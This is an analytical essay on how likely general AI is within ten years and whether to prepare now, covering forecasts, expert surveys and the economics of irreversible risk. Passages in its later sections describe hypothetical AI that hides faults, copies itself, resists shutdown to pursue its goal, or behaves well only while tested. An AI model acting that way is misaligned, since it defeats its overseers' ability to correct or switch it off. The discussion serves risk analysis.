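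An old rule of Laplace's gives one way to estimate how low that starting point should be. If a project has failed for n years and nobody knows anything else about it, the rule puts the chance of success in the next m years at m / (n + m + 1). AI became an organized field at a workshop in 1956, so n is 70, and the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. That is too high, because the rule assumes even odds of success in the first year. Starting instead with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowers the ten-year figure to 2.6%. Getting below 1% requires a first-year chance below about 1 in 900. That is a defensible estimate for 1956, but not the only reasonable one, and the calculation ignores everything that has happened in AI since.

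Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. He found it incredible that a list of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science, drawn up at the end of history, would leave out the present. fergusq replied that neural networks and the main methods for training them are old, and that the only big innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. fergusq added that people were also excited in 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computer, but the first general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years.

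The Lovelace story isn't evidence against a 1% estimate. Chappell said Lovelace should have thought rapid progress unusually likely in her time, while being about 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. If someone in 1843 had given computers a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, that estimate would still have seemed reasonable in 1853.

fergusq also said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is fair to someone who announces that superintelligence will arrive in five years. It is much less fair to someone who says that the chance is 1%, because denying that means being more than 99% sure. Another participant, David Mathers, didn't think general AI within a century was an extraordinary claim at all. If it has a 25% chance in the next hundred years, he said, an even split gives each decade 2.5%, and cutting that fivefold for the next decade still leaves 0.5%.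 Mathers thought 0.5% worth worrying about. It is also half of Chappell's figure for twice the time, so 1% is not a floor that every careful person will reach.

fergusq argued that OpenAI might go bankrupt if it doesn't deliver, so its leaders will say that general AI is near whatever they privately believe. That is a good reason to discount what they say, and some outsiders who take AI risk very seriously are also skeptical of company forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, then explains why it will probably be wrong. Mathers countered that investors have put enormous sums into these companies, which suggests that serious people expect results. fergusq replied that investors make bad bets and that most of the ones fergusq had met did not understand the technology. fergusq has the stronger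 argument. Investors can also profit from good coding tools without general AI ever arriving, so their investments are weak evidence about p. But discounting the companies' forecasts only removes one reason for a high p, without providing a reason for a very low one.

The last line of attack came from Yarrow Bouchard, who agreed that people should defer to climate scientists but not to everyone who is clever and sincere. Plenty of clever people believe in alien visitors. Many more professors are Hindus than expect general AI soon, Bouchard said, so should everyone else give Hindu metaphysics at least 1%? Bouchard added that a 2% forecast is unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without general AI, the person who said 2% and the person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right. (The wider complaint, that such probabilities mean nothing at all, needs its own answer.)

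Mathers replied that supernatural beliefs conflict with basic science and general AI doesn't. He also had in mind Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who are experts by any standard. He said that even LeCun seemed to think about ten years was right, and that Marcus seemed to find 10 to 20 years reasonable. If so, Chappell's 1% is far below what the two best-known skeptics believe. Bouchard is right that counting clever believers proves little. But AI researchers can measure partial progress, and others can check a forecaster's record over many predictions, even though no single 2% forecast can be tested.

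One commenter put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 1 in 10 million. That estimate limits both p, the chance that general AI arrives in that time, and q, the chance that it causes extinction if it does. If p is even 1%, q can be no more than 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence about a technology nobody has built.

fergusq's best point was a different one. Even at 1%, fergusq said, safety work would be a poor use of money, because nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist yet and the field already gets plenty of funding. That is an argument about e, and a low floor under p does nothing to answer it.

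### Cowen, Alexander and radical uncertainty

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, argued that society should go ahead with AI even though nobody can predict what it will do. He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start either, and it was still right to go ahead with them. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine." He thought people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed world would hold together.

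The blogger Scott Alexander wrote an exasperated reply, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Alexander said people had made the same mistake about timing for years, concluding that general AI won't come soon because nobody knows when it will come.

Alexander tried to find a better argument in Cowen's post. Perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, so its chance is 1%. But nothing makes those futures equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more of them. Or perhaps he meant that the chance of a danger counts as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread from person to person, and people took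 this to mean it didn't.

The third possibility was a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, so the base rate for inventions is about zero. Alexander replied that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species disappeared each time, which makes the base rate 100%. This second count is shaky, since an ancestor species that gradually turned into its descendant was not killed by it. Alexander didn't endorse either figure. He argued that choosing the comparison takes as much argument as the original question, and Cowen hadn't offered any.

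The same kind of argument can push p in either direction. Forecasters have many times predicted human-level AI that never came, which favors the skeptic. But critics have also named many tasks they said computers would never do, and computers now do a lot of them.

Alexander overreached when he said that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% chance. AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little, and those can't all have a 50% chance. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine a probability, high or low. Alexander said his own estimate of 33% for extinction came from years of thinking about the subject.

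Cowen's argument is better as advice about how to decide. If nobody can tell whether an intervention will make the distant future better or worse, detailed forecasts are a poor guide, and people may do better to follow a rule with a good record, such as letting new technology develop and fixing problems as they appear. He may also be right that long chains of argument make disaster seem more likely than it is. Neither point requires him to believe that everything will be fine.

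Cowen's argument that nobody can foresee the course of AI is a serious one against a pause. It is weaker against preparing, since people adopted fire and also set up fire brigades. It doesn't support the claim that p is tiny, because if he is right, nobody can foresee that general AI is far off. Cowen himself expected AI to upset most people's plans.

### Surveys and forecasts

The survey that best supports skeptics came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose fellows Etzioni had polled nine years earlier. In 2025 a panel of the association asked AI researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce general AI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. fergusq cited this figure in the discussion with Chappell. It supports the view that bigger models won't be enough. But the panel didn't ask when general AI would arrive, and companies were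 already doing more than making models bigger. The other 24% also didn't agree, which makes it hard for anyone to be 99% sure that general AI is far off.

Other surveys did ask about dates, but with different definitions of general AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence." In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has nearly 2,000 forecasts for general AI, which it defines by four conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that these conditions are too strict because they include robotics, and too loose because they leave out long projects and new scientific ideas.

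The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its spring 2026 survey. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the survey defines general AI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs.

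The table shows a rough probability that general AI will arrive within ten years, calculated from the date by which each forecast gives it a 50% chance of arriving. The calculation assumes that general AI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already, so a 50% chance within N years implies a ten-year chance of 1 − 0.5^(10/N).

| Forecast | Even odds by | Implied chance within ten years |
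|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, first published 2014 | 2040–2050 | about 20% |
| Metaculus in 2020, from 80,000 Hours | about 2070 | about 13% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | about 25% |
| Metaculus in February 2026, from 80,000 Hours | 2033 | about 63% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | 2050 | about 25% |

The assumption is crude, and the last figure should be a little lower, because the panel gave a year only for the case in which general AI arrives before 2100. Still, the results of the broad expert surveys have hardly changed in twelve years. The year they give for a 50% chance of general AI is no earlier than before, and the implied chance has risen from about 20% to about 25%. The Metaculus forecast, by contrast, has risen roughly fivefold.

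None of these numbers is very reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. The questions sound nearly the same, but the date for even odds was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A skeptic who prefers the later date still gets a ten-year chance of about 7%, seventy times the 0.1% in the earlier example.

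Forecasters can at least check their record on smaller questions, and recently most of them have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by December, and they passed $100 billion in July.

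The largest miss was in pure mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By his account, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy."

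### The forecasts of November 2026

The shortest serious forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which was less than fourteen months away. That standard is at least as demanding as the definition of general AI.

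Their main evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

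Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. This surprised them, because three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then extended the new trend in several ways. If it continues in a straight line, AI would replace the best researchers by the summer or early fall of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that workers report gives mid-2028, and the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure give February 2027.

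The similar answers from several methods are less convincing because some of the methods start from the same METR estimate. If that estimate is wrong, those methods would fail together, just as the skeptics' arguments might. The group said it published in a hurry, might have made errors, and couldn't firmly explain why its earlier model had failed.

Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, also moved its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

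### Evidence on the skeptics' side

A skeptic can question the METR estimate. Most of the tests behind it have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and much real work has neither. 凤凰网 reports that with other assumptions about how hard the tests are, METR got speed-ups ranging from a factor of 1.1, which is almost none, to 2.9. The 80% figure was explicitly a guess. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

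The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also been unstable. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said in August that their forecasts had hardly changed, and in November they changed a great deal. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. That is impressive for such an aggressive scenario, but the scenario still predicted faster progress than occurred.

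Good test scores may not carry over to ordinary work either. fergusq pointed to an October 2025 report by Bengio, Hinton and others, which found that AI systems kept improving on standard tests but succeeded less often at realistic workplace tasks. fergusq thought the most important missing ability was continual learning, or learning after training, and said that making models bigger wouldn't supply it. A worker who can't learn on the job is hard to rely on, even if they are good at mathematics. But the report is more than a year old, and a gap between test scores and workplace performance in 2025 is weak evidence that the gap will last ten years.

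The loudest predictions have mostly failed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them, and only one, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. AI had not made radiologists obsolete by 2021 or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks forecasts for their loudness. The result fits Todd's finding that company leaders were a little too optimistic about the technology, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. What the leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

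Some forecasts are too vague to check. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly survey of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, gave no definition. By the report's own count, two of the previous edition's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

Skeptics can also point to the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A machine that could do nearly everything human experts do ought to affect both fairly quickly.

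### How low p can reasonably be

All of this supports doubt about general AI arriving in 2027, but not a probability of only 0.1% that it arrives in the next ten years. A forecast could be too early by several years, or even by five times its own length, and general AI could still arrive within that period.

In 2016, someone who thought superintelligence was more than ten years off agreed with all 80 fellows Etzioni surveyed. A skeptic who says the same about general AI today disagrees with the typical Metaculus forecaster and with two groups that forecast AI for a living, though probably not with the typical academic expert. That position is respectable, but a skeptic who thinks language models only repeat what people already know has to explain how they did what researchers had not expected until 2054. LeCun allows an exception for mathematics and software, where a computer can check the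 answer. He then needs a reason why the exception won't spread, especially since writing software is a large part of AI research.

Forecasters have lately expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, so the skeptic also needs a reason to think future forecasts will err in the other direction. Perhaps reliability, vision and learning on the job are harder than anything AI has mastered so far. If so, it would help to name the ability that AI will be slow to gain and say what result would change the skeptic's mind, as Etzioni later did with a list of warning signs.

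A skeptic who does all that could reasonably put the chance of general AI in the next ten years at about 5%. At 5%, the $10 billion program easily passes if it removes a hundredth of the risk, and just fails if it removes a thousandth.

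## Why an irreversible loss argues against waiting for proof

Those results depend on two assumptions: that q, the chance of catastrophe if general AI arrives and nobody has prepared, is 5%, and that a government must decide now. A skeptic can dispute both. General AI might be fairly safe, which would make q tiny. Or it might be dangerous but give enough warning for people to prepare once they saw it coming.

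### Why a loss of control might be permanent

People often make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Early airliners crashed, investigators worked out why, and later airliners crashed less often. This works as long as the people who find the fault can still fix it.

People might not be able to correct their mistakes with general AI. Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms its own engineers at nearly everything, and the system pursues a goal they didn't intend. To fix this, the company would have to notice the problem, switch the system off and build a better one. But a very capable system might hide the problem or copy itself to other computers. It might also run so much of the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. If people lost a struggle with the system, they would have fewer resources for the next one, and the system would have more.

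Quillette's *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn't Science Fiction* (2020) describes the fastest way this could happen. Once computers are better than people at programming and chip design, they could design smarter AIs, which would design even smarter ones, until no human could meaningfully monitor the process. The essay concludes that extermination is the most likely result, but it shows only how people could lose control, not that the AIs would pursue goals fatal to humans. *The Problem*, which calls for an aggressive policy response, adds that nothing makes AI stop at the human level. If so, the period in which AI is roughly our equal, and mistakes are still easy to fix, could be short.

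People could also lose control slowly. Companies that leave decisions to AI may outcompete those that don't, and after a few decades people may be unable to take those decisions back. They would have more time to object than if the loss were sudden, but there would be no obvious moment to do so.

If AI advances gradually, as LeCun expects, engineers could learn from small failures before large ones become possible, which is a decent reason for a lower q. That reason is weaker if the large failures are of a different kind. For example, engineers can learn from a weak system that tries to resist being switched off and fails, but a strong system might succeed.

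Nobody has measured p or q. *The Problem* quotes two estimates from Hinton. He called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years "a reasonable number," and in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Both figures combine p and q, and the second has no stated time limit, but they still differ widely for estimates from the same person. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published in October, found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios.

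### Pinker's objections

In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who expect AI to seize power confuse intelligence with dominance. In his view, the two go together in humans because of how we evolved, but an engineer designing an intelligent machine has no need to add "ruthless megalomania."

He is right that a machine could be brilliant without wanting to rule anybody, but the people he was answering mostly don't assume that it would want to. Dafoe and Russell had already written in 2016 that the risk arises, even without malevolence, when people give a goal to something more intelligent than they are, can't predict how it will pursue the goal, and may not be able to undo the results. They said that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that it was still unsolved.

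Suppose somebody tells a very capable AI to keep a shipping company profitable for ten years. It can't do that if someone switches it off in the second year, and it can do it better with more money and computers. So it has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, although nobody built it to seek power. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same few sub-goals. It is still a hypothesis, and designers may find ways around it, such as building systems that do one short task and then stop. Pinker's point that a machine needn't seek power should lower q a bit, but it doesn't show that a machine almost certainly won't.

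His second objection is that an accident would require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works." The AI would also have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet stupid enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding a simple instruction.

AI could gain control through many separate decisions, without anyone choosing to hand over everything. A bank might let an AI approve loans, an army might let one plan supply routes, and an AI company might let one write the code for its successor. Each decision could be sensible, and each system could have passed its tests.

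The objection is strongest on testing, because companies do test their systems and have good commercial reasons to. But a test only shows how a system behaves during the test, and an AI that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only then. Nobody can safely find out whether a system would take control if it got the chance, since a realistic test would give it that chance. Ordinary carelessness matters too, and LeCun himself blamed badly designed sandboxes for the recent break-ins by AI agents.

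An AI might understand what people meant and still do something else, just as a good tax lawyer understands what the legislature intended and looks for the loophole anyway. The worry is that training will produce a system whose goals differ from what its designers intended. A cleverer system would understand that difference better but would be no more likely to care about it. Pinker's objection would be very strong if engineers knew how to give an AI exactly the goals they wanted and how to check that they had succeeded. Marcus, who is skeptical of predictions of doom, says nobody can really do that yet, even with language models.

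### Two groups that disagreed about q

The Forecasting Research Institute spent two months trying to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger of AI, and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI risk. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well.

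In April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued on an online forum, and held video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes," questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

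An existential catastrophe, for this purpose, meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start the median skeptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median concerned participant 25%. Two months of argument moved these to 0.12% and 20%. The two groups understood each other fairly well and still hardly budged. Their other answers were more surprising:

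| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

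The third row describes something very close to general AI, and the groups agreed about it almost exactly. So they were not arguing about p at all, at least over the whole century. Dividing the first row by the third gives a rough value for the danger if such AI arrives: about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. (Dividing one median by another is crude, but a gap this large survives a lot of crudeness.)

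Much of the gap comes from timing. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100 because they thought a more intelligent species tends to eliminate less intelligent ones. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they spread the danger over a thousand years. They expected AI to become the main force in the world 405 years later than the concerned group did. On that view, humanity has centuries to learn to live with powerful AI, but the skeptics still saw a 30% chance of severe harm. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

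*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and also found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals.

None of this is enough to determine the true value of q. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. In the larger forecasting tournament that came before it, the gap was much smaller: the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. The superforecasters in that tournament also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. It happened in 2025. The experts were closer, but forecasters who underestimate how quickly AI will gain abilities can still be right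 about how dangerous it is.

The skeptics' figure is low enough to test the argument properly. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, 0.12% comes to about 0.016% per decade. If the $10 billion program from the earlier example removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even when p × q is 0.003%, so at the skeptics' figure it is worth about five times its cost. If it removes only a hundredth, the break-even point rises to 0.03% and the program is not worth its cost. The skeptics' figure also includes the effect of the government response they expected, so the risk with no preparation should be higher. Several of them were uneasy about their own forecasts, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

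### What waiting is worth

Even if q is high, it may be better to prepare later. Economists have a precise account of when waiting is better, which they first developed for decisions about dams and forests.

Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam is worth 10 if the government builds it today and 9 if it builds it next year. The wild valley is worth either 0 or 18, with even odds, and biologists will know which by next year. Building now is better than never building, because the wild valley is worth only 9 on average. Waiting a year is better still, because the government can then build if the valley is worth 0 and preserve it if it is worth 18. Waiting is worth half of 9 plus half of 18, or 13.5 on average. The extra 3.5 over building now is an option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

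Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general result in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The option value exists because only one of the choices can be reversed. A government can dam a wild valley later, but it can't restore the old valley after flooding it. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* the same year, and showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither result requires anyone to dislike risk, and the valley example uses only average payoffs.

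Money spent on preventing an irreversible danger may itself be impossible to recover, so such a danger doesn't always justify early action. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy involves two opposing irreversibilities. A power company that installs filters can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the smoke is harmful and stays in the air for centuries, there is a reason to act early, because waiting does damage that nobody can repair. Which reason is stronger depends on the sizes of the two losses and on how soon better information will come.

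The permanent loss from being unprepared for general AI would be enormous, while the permanent loss from preparing unnecessarily would be $10 billion, or $29 a person. (Some regulations would have far larger unrecoverable costs.) Waiting also has different effects in the two cases. A government that waits leaves the valley as it was, but if it puts off preparing for general AI for a year, companies keep building and research that takes thirty years starts a year later. Leaving the valley alone is more like not releasing an AI system until people understand it better.

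Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied something close to that choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might do great damage, some of it irreversible, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage grows along with the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. The result is about adoption, so it is more relevant to regulation than to research or emergency plans. It also depends on people learning about the danger in time, which they can't do from an accident that kills everyone.

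### How good the warning has to be

We can easily calculate how much warning a government needs before waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose preparing costs 10, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and the chance that general AI arrives and causes a catastrophe if nobody prepares, p × q, is 5%. For simplicity, assume that preparation removes the whole risk.

Preparing now costs 10. Never preparing has an expected cost of 5% × 1,000, or 50. If the government waits, it pays nothing in the 95% of cases where there is no danger. In the dangerous cases, let w be the share in which a usable warning comes in time. The government then pays 10 and is safe. In the rest it loses 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is

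5% × [10w + 1,000(1 − w)] = 50 − 49.5w.

This is less than 10 only if w is above 40/49.5, or about 81%. So a government that waits has to expect a usable warning in more than four out of five dangerous cases. The answer depends heavily on how likely the danger is:

| p × q | Waiting is better if a warning comes in time in more than |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | any share of cases |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 81% |
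| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 96% |

Under these assumptions, a skeptic with a low enough p × q should wait regardless of the warnings, because preparing isn't worth its cost. But the assumptions are very unfavorable to preparation, since they make a catastrophe only a hundred times as bad as the cost of preventing it. With the dollar figures used earlier, a skeptic who puts both p and q at 5%, and thinks the $10 billion program removes a hundredth of the risk, should wait only if w is above about 88%.

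Two of the example's simplifications make waiting look better than it is. The first is that warnings come only when the danger is real. If they also came in a fifth of the safe cases, the government would sometimes pay for preparation it didn't need, and the 81% would rise to about 85%. The second is that late preparation works as well as early preparation. If it works only half as well, waiting costs at least 25.5 even when the warning always comes, so waiting is never better than preparing now.

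A warning is therefore usable only if it arrives early enough for the slowest part of the work, people believe it, and they act on it. If each condition had a 90% chance of being met once the previous one had been, w would be about 73%, which is too low.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, whose 2016 survey came up earlier, thought the warnings would be good enough. In February 2020 he published an article in MIT Technology Review that proposed watching for "canaries," after the birds that miners once took underground to detect bad air. When an AI gained a fundamental new ability, a canary would collapse, and people would know that human-level AI was on the horizon. He named four:

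- AI that frames its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive, picks out parallel parking as a weakness and practices it.
- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues.
- Limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He wrote that the first was nowhere near dying. For the fourth, he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one."

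Chatbots available since 2022 have reached the milestone set by the fourth canary. Self-driving cars have also advanced. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, though only in areas the company has chosen. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* counts both driving and the Turing test itself among the feats that AI has now achieved.

In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues at Google had a chatbot interview actors who played patients, and it diagnosed them more accurately than primary-care doctors did. That covers much of Etzioni's description of an AI doctor, but not examining a body or taking responsibility for a patient over several years.

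The first canary is the hardest to judge. AI systems now help with AI research, and they help a lot if METR is right in its guess that they account for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Choosing an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next is much of what Etzioni meant. But people still set most of the larger goals, and a skeptic could say that the systems only frame small problems within a larger one that people chose.

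Two of Etzioni's four canaries have collapsed or nearly collapsed in less than seven years, and the other two seem to be weakening. Etzioni promised that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. Some preparation did follow. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several countries set up institutes to study advanced AI. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that while South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate, the American center mainly covers weapons and cybersecurity. These institutions are worth having, but they aren't off-switches or red lines, and it is hard to argue that they exist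 because anyone was watching Etzioni's canaries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered Etzioni's article two days after it appeared. In *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"*, Kokotajlo (2020) agreed that none of the canaries, Etzioni's warning signs of superintelligence, had died yet, and that machines probably wouldn't frame their own learning problems within ten years. But he objected that the canaries might give too little warning. An AI that can do everything a doctor does is already most of the way to general AI, so there may be very little time left when that canary dies. Etzioni's claim that there would be ample time afterwards is also hard to reconcile with his description of the canaries as signs that superintelligence is "around the corner."

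On February 27, 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading, Kokotajlo compared relying on advance warning of general AI to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation because a local outbreak would give warning first. The comparison is only partly fair, because health agencies had seen many epidemics and knew what to prepare for, while researchers know much less about general AI. He also thought it naive to expect off-switches and red lines to be enough. If he is right, preparation is harder and will take longer, which makes the problem of time worse.

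Etzioni could fairly reply that AI reached the conversation milestone in 2022 and that, four years later, most people would say general AI still hasn't arrived. That is a longer warning than Kokotajlo's argument might suggest. Whether it was long enough depends on what people needed to do in that time.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes asking experts in several fields which abilities AI still lacks, then having them draw a map with an arrow wherever progress on one ability would allow progress on another. The abilities with many outgoing arrows are the canaries. Etzioni picked finished products, which sit at the end of such a map. An ability near the beginning might give an earlier warning, but it would be easier to dismiss because there would be less to see.

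### Smoke and fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, doubts that any sign would be clear enough. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody did anything, even as they started to cough.

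Yudkowsky thinks the students held back because they were afraid of looking foolish in front of the others. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish walking out. He claims there will be plenty of signs that general AI is coming, but no shared signal that lets people act on them without embarrassment.

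One reason he gives is that people close to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. People who knew less than Wright and Fermi had even less chance of foreseeing these breakthroughs. Another reason is that every success can be explained in a way that makes it seem less impressive. The first impressive things computers do tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated, so when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the natural conclusion was that chess is easier than it looks.

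Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where nearly all the famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Scores were then 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but it was much closer to failing than anyone had expected. Researchers who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years should not be sure what it will be unable to do in ten.

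A reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it comes up 1. The expected number of rolls left is always 20, even just before the 1 appears. If progress toward general AI were like that, watching it would give no warning that general AI was near.

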